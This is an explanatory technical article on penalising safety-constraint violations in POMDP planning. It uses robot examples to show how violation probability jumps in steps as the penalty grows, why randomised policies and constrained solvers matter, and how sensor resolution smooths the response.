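# Penalties for breaking safety constraints in POMDP planning

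## What a penalty asks the planner to do

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which the agent gets only noisy information about its situation. Engineers use POMDPs to plan for robots, vehicles and other machines that have to act under uncertainty. Many of these machines also have to respect a safety constraint, such as not hitting anything or staying out of a certain zone. The simplest way to include a constraint in the model is to subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward whenever the agent breaks it. The designer then has to choose the size of the penalty, but usually has in mind a limit on the probability of a violation. The two are related, but the designer can't work out one directly from the other.

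### The model

Suppose a warehouse cart has to reach its charging dock. A narrow aisle gets it there in 20 steps and a wide one in 30. There is a one-in-five chance that a pallet is in the narrow aisle, and the cart will hit it if it goes that way. For now, we assume that a collision is only a scrape and the cart carries on to the dock.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, which in this example is where the cart is and whether the pallet is in the aisle. An action is what the cart can do at a step, such as move forward or turn, and an observation is what its sensor returns. The planner is never given the state itself, so it works with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given all actions and observations so far. Suppose that the probability that the pallet is in the aisle starts at 0.2, and that the cart gets one free reading at the fork, "blocked"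 or "clear", which is correct with probability 0.8. After a "blocked" reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5. After a "clear" reading, it falls to 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, or for every history of actions and observations. "Take the narrow aisle if the reading is clear, otherwise the wide one" is a policy. To compare policies, the designer assigns a reward to each step (the cart loses 1 point per step) and adds up the rewards over the run. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t; with γ = 1 there is no discounting. Since chance affects the outcome, the planner maximises the average of this sum, called the expected total reward. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual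 Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) includes the same elements in its formal definition, along with a transition model (how actions change the state) and an observation model (how likely each reading is).

### Two objectives

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π before any penalty, and p(π) for its violation probability, the chance that it breaks the constraint at least once during a run. With a penalty of M points, the planner solves

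maximise R(π) − M × p(π).

The designer usually wants the solution to a different problem. With δ for the risk limit, the highest violation probability the designer will accept, it is

maximise R(π), subject to p(π) ≤ δ.

The designer's task is to find an M for which the policy that solves the first problem also solves the second.

For the cart, three policies are worth considering. Without discounting and with M = 100 they score as follows.

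| Policy | Expected steps | Violation probability | Score at M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the wide aisle | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Follow the sensor | 23.2 | 0.04 | −27.2 |
| Always take the narrow aisle | 20 | 0.20 | −40 |

With M = 100, the best policy is to follow the sensor. This is also the right policy for a designer with a risk limit of 5 percent, since it is the fastest of the three policies that stay under the limit. But the penalised problem does not include the risk limit, so a designer with a limit of 3 percent would get the same policy from M = 100, with a violation probability of 4 percent. M = 100 gives the right policy for the 5 percent limit because of the lengths of the aisles and the quality of the sensor. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) repeats a warning from Undurti and How (2010) that models built this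 way are over-sensitive to the chosen penalty and yield policies that take too much risk or too little.

### Why designers use penalties anyway

A penalty keeps the problem in the form that every standard solver accepts, with a single reward function whose sum is maximised. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) defines the penalised reward for a step as the ordinary reward minus M times the probability that the step leads to failure. Failure ends the mission in this setting, so it can happen at most once. Without discounting, the penalties therefore add up to M × p(π), where p(π) is the probability that policy π fails, and the solver needs no separate method for handling safety.

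A penalty is easier to plan with than a limit on total risk. With a penalty, the best action from a given belief depends only on what can happen from there on, and planning algorithms rely on this to break a long problem into small ones. A limit on total risk removes that independence. If the cart takes a chance after one reading, less of the allowed risk is left for the other, so the solver has to plan the two branches together. Khonji and colleagues show that when the planning horizon has a fixed length, a standard search solves an ordinary POMDP in polynomial time, whereas the versions with a limit are NP-hard at a horizon of only two steps, even if the agent observes the state perfectly. (NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows.) Solvers for the constrained problem exist, but they are harder to build and run.

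Designers often combine task goals and safety penalties into a single reward. Jamgochian and colleagues describe this as common practice, with the drawback that someone has to set the weights.

The literature uses "penalty" for two different constructions. *CSPO* (2026), a work on safe reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error), describes methods that penalize the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so a policy under the limit incurs no penalty. *CSPO* notes that the right coefficient still depends on the problem, and that with smooth penalty functions it typically has to grow without bound before the solution matches the constrained one exactly. The fixed penalty M is cruder because it doesn't take the designer's limit into account and penalizes every violation, even when the policy is well within that limit.

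### The penalty as a price

The penalty M sets the exchange rate between risk and reward. A planner that maximises R − M × p will accept an increase of Δp in violation probability whenever the increase brings more than M × Δp in reward. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point and a collision subtracts 100, ignoring discounting and whether a collision ends the run. Then saving 10 steps offsets a 10 percent risk of collision, and saving 60 steps offsets a 60 percent risk. The objective sets no upper limit on risk, so the planner will accept a level the designer would call unacceptable if the shortcut saves enough steps.

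M also has meaning only relative to the other rewards. If the designer later wants the cart to hurry and deducts 2 points per step instead of 1, saving 10 steps will offset a 20 percent risk of the 100-point penalty, where previously it took 20 steps. By this measure the system is half as cautious, even though the penalty hasn't changed. Ayton and Williams make the general point that the best choice of M depends on the values of the rewards.

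A penalty is sometimes exactly what the designer wants. If a collision means a repair bill of 100 dollars and each step of delay costs 1 dollar, the penalised objective is the designer's true objective, and there is no separate limit on collisions to enforce. Ayton and Williams themselves think a constant limit is too rigid. They argue that mission designers will tolerate a greater chance of failure for a much more rewarding mission, though this tolerance grows more slowly as the reward rises. They therefore let the limit depend on the expected reward, and the designer can still state it as a probability.

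*REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example in the reward it uses for its baseline methods. In its 3D navigation task, an agent with noisy motion and position readings must move through a box-shaped space to a goal without entering a hazard or hitting any of eight obstacles. The agent gets +50 for reaching the goal, −1 per step and −100 for an unsafe event, with γ = 0.99. According to the paper, the −1 reflects the longer paths in three dimensions, the −100 discourages risky shortcuts, and the magnitudes stay around 100 to avoid destabilising training. The paper describes the reward as keeping a priority order, with safety above task completion, and task completion above progress and efficiency.

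The penalty does not give safety strict priority, under which no number of saved steps would justify any collision risk. In the cart example, without discounting or termination, saving ten steps offsets a collision risk of 10 percent. Including both changes this figure little. Suppose that an unsafe event ends the run and γ = 0.99. An endless string of −1s then adds up to −100, the same as one penalty, so a run that ends in a collision scores about −100 whether the collision comes early or late. A run that reaches the goal after T steps scores about −100 + 149 × 0.99^T. Cutting ten steps from the route makes the second term about 10.6 percent larger, which offsets a collision risk of about 9.5 percent.

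Chen and colleagues call this reward a proxy and do not use it to judge results. They count a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal with no safety violation. The best of the four reinforcement-learning agents trained on the reward succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. This doesn't show that the penalty was too small, because a run also fails if the agent never reaches the goal. An overly cautious policy can therefore have the same success rate as a reckless one.

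### What exactly the penalty multiplies

So far M has multiplied the chance of at least one violation. Many published methods limit or penalise something else, and the different quantities are easy to confuse when they are all called safety cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out the formal versions. The violation probability is the chance that the agent is in an unsafe state at any step of the run. The expected number of violations is the average number of unsafe steps. The expected discounted cost is a similar average that weights an unsafe step at time t by γ^t, and in general each step can have its own cost, not just 0 or 1.

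Suppose a robot must keep out of a marked zone, and compare two policies. Policy A enters the zone in one run out of ten, but once in, it stays for ten steps, starting at step 100. Policy B clips the corner of the zone in every second run, for a single step, at step 10. With γ = 0.99:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 1.0 | 0.5 |
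| Expected discounted cost | 0.35 | 0.45 |

B is five times as likely to break the constraint, but A has twice as many unsafe steps on average. If the designer subtracts 100 points for each unsafe step, without discounting, A loses 100 points per run on average and B loses 50. Other rewards being equal, the planner will choose B. That may be right if the harm comes from time spent in the zone, as with radiation, but it is wrong if a single entry is disastrous. With discounting, the planner will choose A instead, only because A's violations come late.

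Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many robot specifications limit the probability of a collision during an episode, which is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. A designer can choose the costs so that meeting the cost limit guarantees meeting the probability limit, but the converse does not hold.

The guarantee holds because the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations, an inequality Wachi and colleagues state for unsafe states. A run with no violations adds 0 to both quantities, while a run with several adds 1 to the probability and more than 1 to the expected number. A limit of 0.2 on the expected number therefore keeps the violation probability at or below 0.2. However, the limit also rules out some policies that already meet that probability bound.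 Policy A has a violation probability of only 0.1, but its expected number of violations is five times the limit.

The two quantities are equal when a violation can happen only once. *Vulcan* ensures this by ending the mission at the first failure. If the run continues after a violation, the designer can add a yes-or-no state variable that records whether one has occurred, and apply the penalty M only when it first switches to yes. Without discounting, the average penalty is then exactly M × p(π).

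Discounting breaks the equality even so. A proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows what is left of it. If the agent can pass through the unsafe state only once, the expected discounted cost equals

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^h × (probability of a violation by step h), summed over h = 0, 1, 2, …

The expected discounted cost of a first violation is the probability that it happens before a random stopping time, as though the run had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. At γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, and a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision. A policy whose collisions all came at that step could collide in 27 percent of its runs and still satisfy a limit of 0.10 on expected discounted cost. Discounting shrinks a penalty M in the same way, so 100 points count as only 37 in the planner's sum when the danger is 100 steps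 ahead. A designer who wants M to multiply the actual probability of a violation has to leave the penalty undiscounted or correct for the delay.

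## Why the chance of violation jumps as the penalty grows

Even when the penalty M applies at most once per run and is not discounted, as assumed from here on, the violation probability is hard to control by adjusting M. As M rises from zero, the probability may stay the same over a wide range of penalties and then, at one particular value, drop far below the highest level the designer was willing to accept.

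### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes to a customer. The direct route has an expected reward of 100, before any penalty, and a 10 percent chance of collision. The careful route has a reward of 70 and a 4 percent chance. A long detour has a reward of 60 and no risk. The risk limit is 5 percent, so the designer wants the careful route, which has the higher reward of the two routes under the limit.

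With a penalty of M, the direct route scores 100 − 0.10M, the careful route 70 − 0.04M, and the detour 60.

| M | Detour | Careful route | Direct route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | Direct |
| 200 | 60 | 62 | 80 | Direct |
| 300 | 60 | 58 | 70 | Direct |
| 399 | 60 | 54.04 | 60.1 | Direct |
| 401 | 60 | 53.96 | 59.9 | Detour |
| 600 | 60 | 46 | 40 | Detour |

Below M = 400 the robot takes the direct route, which has twice the permitted risk. Above 400 it takes the detour, which has no risk but earns 10 points less than the careful route. No penalty makes it take the careful route, because that route beats the detour only when 70 − 0.04M > 60, or M < 250, and beats the direct route only when 70 − 0.04M > 100 − 0.10M, or M > 500.

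A switching value is a penalty M at which two policies tie for the best score and the planner switches from one to the other. The only one here is 400. Two routes also score equally at 250 and at 500, but a third route scores higher at both penalties, so the planner's choice doesn't change.

The planner's best score hardly changes at the switch, going from 60.1 at M = 399 to 60 at M = 401, but the violation probability falls from 10 percent to zero and the reward before penalties falls from 100 to 60. A designer who watched only the score while adjusting M would miss the switch.

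### The upper concave envelope

A plot of expected reward (vertical axis) against violation probability (horizontal axis) shows why the careful route loses at every penalty. Each deterministic policy is a point on the plot. All points with the same penalised score c lie on the line R = c + M × p, which has slope M and meets the vertical axis at height c. To maximise the score, the planner chooses a policy on the highest such line that touches any of the points.

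A nearly flat ruler touches the direct route first, because that is the highest point, while a steep one touches the detour first. At a slope of 400, the ruler touches both at once, and its height at p = 0.04 is 76, six points above the careful route.

The ruler can land only on the upper concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve on or above all the points. A concave curve's slope never increases from left to right. In this example, the envelope is the straight segment from the detour to the direct route.

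The planner never chooses a policy below the envelope, because some other policy always has a higher penalised score. Either another policy sits directly above the lower one on the plot, with the same violation probability and more reward, or the segment joining two other policies passes above it. In the first case, the policy above scores higher at every M. In the second, some weighted average of the two policies has the same violation probability and a higher reward, so it also scores higher at every M. Its score is the weighted average of the two policies' scores, so at least one of them scores at least that much. For the careful route, that average is 60 percent detour and 40 percent direct route. It has a violation probability of 4 percent and a reward of 76, so it scores 6 points more than the careful route at every M, and either the detour or the direct route scores at least as much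 as the average.

Comparing slopes is a quick way to check a policy in the middle. From the detour to the careful route, the reward rises by 10 for an extra risk of 0.04, a slope of 250. From the careful route to the direct route, it rises by 30 for an extra 0.06, a slope of 500. The slope increases, so the careful route lies under the envelope. If the careful route's reward were 80 instead of 70, the slopes would be 500 and 333, and the planner would choose that route at any penalty between them.

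The warehouse cart has this more convenient arrangement. Switching from the wide aisle to the sensor-following policy saves 6.8 steps and adds 0.04 to the risk, a slope of 170. Switching again to the narrow aisle saves another 3.2 steps and adds another 0.16, a slope of 20. The planner therefore follows the sensor at any penalty between 20 and 170, which is why M = 100 gave the right policy for a 5 percent limit.

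The careful route is Pareto optimal among the three because no other single route is both safer and more rewarding. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) write in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that each set of penalty coefficients has a different optimal solution, and link this to Pareto optimality. That claim is misleading when there are finitely many deterministic policies. Here, all penalties from 0 up to 400 have the same solution, and the careful route is the solution for none of them.

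### Why the risk only falls, and where the steps lie

Take two penalties M₁ < M₂. Let π₁ be a best policy at M₁, with reward R₁ and violation probability p₁, and let π₂ be a best policy at M₂, with R₂ and p₂. Since each is best at its own penalty,

R₁ − M₁p₁ ≥ R₂ − M₁p₂

R₂ − M₂p₂ ≥ R₁ − M₂p₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards gives (M₂ − M₁)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0. The first factor is positive, so p₁ ≥ p₂, which means that raising the penalty never raises the violation probability. The first inequality then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ M₁(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0, so the expected reward before penalties never rises either.

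This proof assumes that the planner finds a true maximum at both penalties. It doesn't depend on how many policies there are, what the agent can observe or how the planner breaks ties.

The same two inequalities show where a drop occurs. If p₁ is greater than p₂, dividing by the difference gives

M₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂) / (p₁ − p₂) ≤ M₂.

As M₁ approaches a switching value from below and M₂ approaches it from above, the ratio stays between them, so the switching value must equal the ratio. The chance of violation therefore jumps where M equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in risk. For the direct route and the detour, this is (100 − 60) / (0.10 − 0) = 400.

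The violation probability falls in steps because the planner has finitely many policies to choose from. In a POMDP with a fixed number of decisions and finitely many actions and observations, a deterministic policy is a table with one action for each history. With two actions, two observations and three decisions, the first made before any observation, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. The best policy's violation probability can therefore take at most 128 values, and it can change only by jumping from one to another as the penalty M rises.

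A policy with expected reward R and violation probability p scores R − M × p under penalty M. As M grows, each policy's score falls in a straight line at rate p, and the planner chooses the policy whose line is highest. Its behaviour and violation probability therefore stay the same until another policy's line overtakes the current one, and the violation probability jumps at that point.

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Ayton and Williams give its order as |A| raised to the power B^(n−1), where |A| is the number of actions, B is the largest number of outcomes an action can have, and n is the number of decisions. In a longer problem, the chance of violation can therefore fall in many more and much smaller steps, but having more policies doesn't guarantee this. For example, adding a thousand policies below the segment from the detour to the direct route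 would not change the jump at 400.

### What a coin toss adds

A randomised policy chooses each action, or the whole plan, at random. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before it leaves and takes the direct route on heads and the detour on tails. Its expected reward is 80, which is 10 points more than the careful route earns, and its violation probability is 5 percent, which just meets the limit.

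If the robot takes the direct route with probability q and otherwise the detour, its violation probability is 0.10q and its reward is 60 + 40q. As q goes from 0 to 1, these points trace the segment that forms the envelope, so the robot can reach every point on the envelope by randomising. The best reward under a risk limit δ is therefore the envelope's height at δ, which is 60 + 400δ for limits up to 10 percent.

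Kim, Lee and colleagues show in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that the best randomised policy in a constrained POMDP can be strictly better than the best deterministic one. With K limits, the linear program they use to choose an action at each belief has a solution that mixes at most K + 1 options. With a single limit, it mixes at most two, as in the coin toss.

A mixture that takes the direct route with probability q has a penalised score of 60 + q(40 − 0.10M). The best q is 1 when M is below 400, because the bracket is positive, and 0 when M is above 400, because the bracket is negative. At exactly 400 every mixture scores 60, so a planner that maximises this score can't distinguish the fair coin from always taking the detour or always taking the direct route, which breaks the limit.

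A penalty of 400 gives the right value, even though it doesn't select the right policy. For any M, the planner's best penalised score plus M × δ is at least as high as the reward of any policy that meets the limit, because such a policy loses at most M × δ to the penalty. With δ = 0.05, this bound is 70 + 15 = 85 at M = 300 and 60 + 25 = 85 at M = 500. It is lowest at M = 400, where it is 60 + 20 = 80, which equals the reward of the coin toss.

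This is a general feature of constrained problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that, in the constrained learning problems it studies, the lowest upper bound on reward obtained by varying the penalties equals the best reward the constraints allow. The paper also proves that, at the penalties that give this lowest bound, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalized problem. Other policies can be optimal for the penalized problem too, and some of them may be bad. In the paper's example, an agent has to divide its time between regions, and every policy ties at those penalties.

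They expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, whatever the rewards, while a constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. At the right penalty, both kinds of policy must be optimal, so they must tie.

In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty is enough to solve a constrained problem "the scalarization fallacy". He compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she plays if Bob picks his move uniformly at random. She should still play uniformly at random, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. Similarly, the solution to a constrained problem has to keep its value even if someone then changes the penalty.

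With the limit included, the robot's objective is R − M × (p − δ), which is 60 + 40q − M × (0.10q − 0.05) for mixing probability q. This is independent of M only if q = 0.5, the fair coin. A solver that adjusts M can use this condition to build the right mixture, but a planner with a fixed penalty can't, because the condition depends on δ, which doesn't appear in the penalised objective.

### What "no penalty works" means

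The claim that no penalty works for some problem means that no penalty makes the planner return the best policy within the risk limit. A penalty can still keep the robot within the limit, and any M above 400 keeps it within 5 percent. The exact claim depends on the risk limit and on whether the designer allows randomisation.

| Risk limit | Best deterministic policy | Penalties that select it | Best randomised policy | Penalties that select it |
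|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detour | Above 400 | Detour | Above 400 |
| Between 0 and 4% | Detour | Above 400 | Mixture of detour and direct | None; ties at 400 |
| From 4% to just under 10% | Careful route | None | Mixture of detour and direct | None; ties at 400 |
| 10% or more | Direct route | Below 400 | Direct route | Below 400 |

With deterministic policies and a 5 percent limit, no penalty M makes the careful route even tied for best. Ayton and Williams published an example of the same kind. With randomised policies, the right mixture is tied for best at M = 400, but no penalty makes it the only best policy, so a standard solver will usually return one of the two pure routes.

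A designer may have good reasons to rule out randomisation. Ayton and Williams cite arguments that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and add that mission planners can interpret and repeat a deterministic policy more easily. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, with autonomous driving as one application where it would be hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. He thinks carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers could help with reproducibility but not with accountability or explainability.

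Ruling out randomisation lowers the robot's expected reward by 10 points at the 5 percent limit. It also makes computation harder. Szepesvári explains that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard when the agent observes the state fully. If the designer states the limit directly, the best deterministic reward still rises in steps: 60 for limits under 4 percent, 70 from 4 percent to just under 10 percent, and 100 from 10 percent up. But the robot never exceeds the limit, and it does take the careful route.

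A penalty can also select the right policy but rank the others badly. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings they can produce. They point out that the rest of the ranking matters in practice because training often fails to find the top policy. Suppose the limit is 3 percent and M is 450. The detour correctly ranks first with 60, but the direct route is second with 55 and the careful route last with 52. If the search misses the detour, the planner will choose the direct route, which has a 10 percent risk, over the careful route, which has a 4 percent risk.

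### The expected-utility defence

An economist might say that the jump in the chance of violation is the correct response to a change in how bad a collision is. If a collision is as bad for the designer as losing 390 points of reward, the direct route is worth 61 and the detour 60, so the robot should go direct. If a collision is as bad as losing 410 points, the direct route is worth 59 and the robot should take the detour. The best decision changes suddenly because the robot has to pick one route.

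The defence relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates for sequential decisions. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over possible runs. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be ranked, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires that the ranking has no cycles. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to one between B and C with the same odds. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function.

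Splitting this utility into rewards for separate steps requires a further condition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives one that yields the usual sum of rewards. The defence of the jump needs only the original four conditions.

The defence is convincing if M is the true loss. It also shows that an error in M near the switching value does little harm. Suppose the true loss from a collision is 410 but the designer sets M to 390. The robot takes the direct route, worth 59, instead of the detour, worth 60, so the designer loses one point. In general, setting M too low near the switch loses at most a tenth of the error, because the two routes' collision risks differ by 0.1. A small change in M near 400 can therefore change the robot's route while barely affecting the designer's welfare. The designer also loses nothing when the planner ignores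 the careful route, because that route is never the best option, however large the loss from a collision.

All this assumes that the designer knows the loss. Kim and colleagues point out that people who work with these systems usually have established performance measures and find value functions hard to understand. Experts on spoken dialogue systems are more comfortable with a task completion rate. In wireless communications, a device that borrows a channel allocated to someone else has to show regulators that it stays under a maximum collision rate. Nobody in these cases has stated the loss from a failure in units of reward. Kim and colleagues describe designers who balance the objectives by hand until an expert is satisfied with the policy.

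M then measures no real loss, and the designer adjusts it only to reach a target. The argument that errors near the switch matter little no longer applies, because it depends on comparing them with a true loss of about 400. A robot operator who sets M to 399 to meet a 5 percent collision rule will get a 10 percent collision rate, which breaks the rule however close the penalised scores were.

A defender of expected utility can answer that a designer who wants the careful route has inconsistent preferences. Preferring it to the detour implies a collision penalty of less than 250 points, while preferring it to the direct route implies a penalty of more than 500. The reward numbers may be wrong. If the careful route is really worth 80 to the designer, a penalty between 333 and 500 would justify it. There is also no inconsistency when a regulator sets the limit, because the limit needn't reflect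 how bad the designer considers a collision.

### Odd consequences of a risk limit

Risk limits can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example of a constrained objective. The same reversal occurs with the three routes. Under a 5 percent limit, the careful route is better than the direct route because the direct route isn't allowed. Now suppose the robot flips a fair coin and takes the detour on tails. If it takes the careful route on heads, the plan has a reward of 65 and a risk of 2 percent. If it takes the direct route on heads, the plan has a reward of 80 and a risk of 5 percent. Both plans meet the limit, so the second is better. Adding the same chance of a detour to both options has reversed the preference between the careful and direct routes.

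Continuity fails as well, because the risk limit replaces a jump in the robot's behaviour with a jump in how the designer judges it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on objectives with strict priorities, describes the axiom as requiring the valuation of a lottery to change smoothly as its probabilities vary. Under the limit, the fair coin is better than the detour, which is better than the direct route. Continuity therefore requires some lottery between the fair coin and the direct route to be exactly as good as the detour. But the fair coin is already at the limit, so even a one-in-a-million chance of replacing it with the direct route raises the risk to 5.000005 percent and makes the plan unacceptable, which means no such lottery exists.

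Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards, looks limiting for problems with constraints. Bowling and colleagues reply that such constraints can violate the axioms under which the hypothesis holds. They disagree about whether a constraint is a proper goal, but neither expects a single fixed reward to reproduce a constrained objective in general.

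The hardest consequence to accept is that a designer with a 5 percent limit strictly prefers the coin toss to either plan alone. An expected-utility maximiser never would, because a coin toss between two plans is worth the average of the two. Whether the designer's preference is reasonable depends partly on how many runs the limit covers. Over 1,000 deliveries, the coin toss leads to 50 collisions on average and the careful route to 40, and an operator allowed 50 might well accept the extra ten for another 10,000 points of reward. For a single delivery, if the coin lands heads, the robot sets off with a 10 percent chance of a collision, and a designer who applied the limit at that point would call it back.

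With these rewards, no collision penalty makes the careful route the best choice. A 5 percent limit on the whole plan's chance of collision isn't enough either, because the coin toss also meets that limit and earns more. A designer who still wants the careful route needs a further rule, such as a ban on randomisation or a limit that still applies after the coin has landed.

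## How sensing decides whether the response is a staircase or a smooth curve

The delivery robot chose among three routes whose risks it knew in advance. A robot that can check for danger first has more options, because it can go ahead after some sensor readings and hold back after others. How finely the sensor distinguishes levels of danger largely determines whether the robot's violation probability falls in steps or smoothly as the penalty rises.

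### A threshold on the belief

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to cross a vehicle lane. There is a 0.2 probability of a hazard, such as an approaching forklift. Crossing earns 10 points whether or not the hazard is there, refusing earns 0, and crossing in front of the hazard breaks the constraint and costs M. If b is the robot's belief that the hazard is present, crossing scores 10 − M × b on average, so the robot crosses when

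b < 10 / M.

The threshold falls smoothly as M rises, from 0.5 at M = 20 to 0.1 at M = 100 and 0.05 at M = 200. But the robot's behaviour changes only when the threshold passes a belief that the robot can hold when it decides.

A third action, such as looking again, adds a second threshold. The standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) use in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. With one decision left, the agent opens a door only if its belief b that the tiger is behind that door is below 0.10. The expected score for opening is 10 × (1 − b) − 100 × b, which equals the −1 for listening at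 b = 0.10. With a penalty of M instead of 100, the threshold is 11 / (10 + M).

When more decisions remain, the threshold also depends on the value of later readings, and the best policy may not have a single threshold. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives conditions under which the best action changes in only one direction as the belief rises. With two actions, such a policy is a step function, so finding it only requires finding the belief at which the action changes.

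Problems with more than two states are harder because a belief is then a list of probabilities, and some pairs of lists have no natural order from safer to more dangerous. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) adds threshold rules to a constrained version of the tiger problem and solves it at three cost budgets, but reports that the method needs such an ordering and doesn't suit every problem.

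### A sensor with two readings

Suppose the robot at the lane gets one reading, "hazard" or "clear", and the sensor is right 85 percent of the time. After "hazard", its belief that there is a hazard is (0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.17 / 0.29, or 0.586. After "clear", the belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. The robot can't have any other belief when it decides, so changing M can produce only three kinds of behaviour.

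| Penalty M | Behaviour | Violation probability | Expected reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17.1 | Always crosses | 0.20 | 10 |
| 17.1 to 236.7 | Crosses after "clear" | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| Above 236.7 | Never crosses | 0 | 0 |

The robot's behavior changes when M passes 10 / 0.586 and again when it passes 10 / 0.042. Raising M from 20 to 200 does not change what the robot does, because the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.05 without passing either belief. Raising it from 230 to 240 stops the robot from crossing at all.

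With a 5 percent risk limit, any M from about 18 to 236 gives the best deterministic policy that meets the limit. If the limit is 2 percent, the only deterministic policy that meets it is never to cross. The careful route was a better option that lay below the upper concave envelope, but no such option exists here, because the sensor has only two outputs and no rule based on them gives a risk between 0 and 3 percent without a coin toss.

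### A sensor with a graded reading

We now replace the sensor with one that returns a number x, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is 0 if the lane is safe and d if there is a hazard. A larger d means the sensor separates the two cases better.

Write f for the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1. Crossing earns 10 if the lane is safe and 10 − M if it isn't, so for M above 10 the robot crosses when

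0.8 × f(x) × 10 > 0.2 × f(x − d) × (M − 10).

The ratio f(x − d) / f(x) equals exp(dx − d²/2), which turns the condition into exp(dx − d²/2) < 40 / (M − 10). Taking logarithms and solving for x, the robot crosses when its reading is below the cut-off

t = d/2 − ln((M − 10) / 40) / d.

When M is 10 or less, crossing is worthwhile even with a certain hazard, so the robot always crosses. Otherwise it breaks the constraint if there is a hazard and the reading still falls below t. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the violation probability is

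p = 0.2 × Φ(t − d).

For d = 2, the results are as follows.

| M | Cut-off t | Violation probability | Expected reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.49 | 6.1% | 8.1 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 3.2% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 1.6% | 6.0 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.8% | 4.8 |

Each doubling of M cuts the risk by roughly half, with no jumps. The designer with a 2 percent limit can now set M to about 80 and earn 6.3 points. With the two-reading sensor, the only way to meet that limit was never to cross.

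The curve is smooth because the new sensor gives continuous readings, not because it is more accurate. If an engineer labelled every reading below 1 "clear" and every reading above 1 "hazard", the labels would be right 84 percent of the time, slightly less often than the original sensor. The labels would also bring back the staircase, because the robot could no longer distinguish a reading of 0.9 from one of −2. Designers often simplify readings this way to make a POMDP easier to solve, but they lose fine control of the risk.

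The plot of reward against violation probability shows why the response is smooth. Raising the cut-off slightly makes the robot cross at a few more readings, all with about the same belief b. Each extra crossing adds 10 points of reward and b of risk, so the curve's slope there is 10 / b. As the cut-off rises, b rises too, and the slope falls steadily. The curve is therefore strictly concave, with no straight stretches. A line with slope M touches it at exactly one point, which slides along the curve as M changes.

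### Weak sensors

A graded reading doesn't help much if it carries little information about the hazard. The next table compares d = 2 with d = 0.2 over a narrow range of penalties.

| M | Violation probability, d = 2 | Violation probability, d = 0.2 | Expected reward before penalty, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 18.2% | 9.3 |
| 45 | 3.5% | 14.3% | 7.7 |
| 50 | 3.2% | 9.2% | 5.2 |
| 55 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 3.0 |
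| 60 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.5 |

With the weak sensor, raising M from 45 to 60 cuts the robot's risk from 14 percent to about 2 percent and its reward by four-fifths. The response is still continuous, but it is almost a jump. A designer who wants a violation probability between 4 and 5 percent can choose any M from about 31 to 39 when d = 2, but must choose M between 54.9 and 56.4 when d = 0.2.

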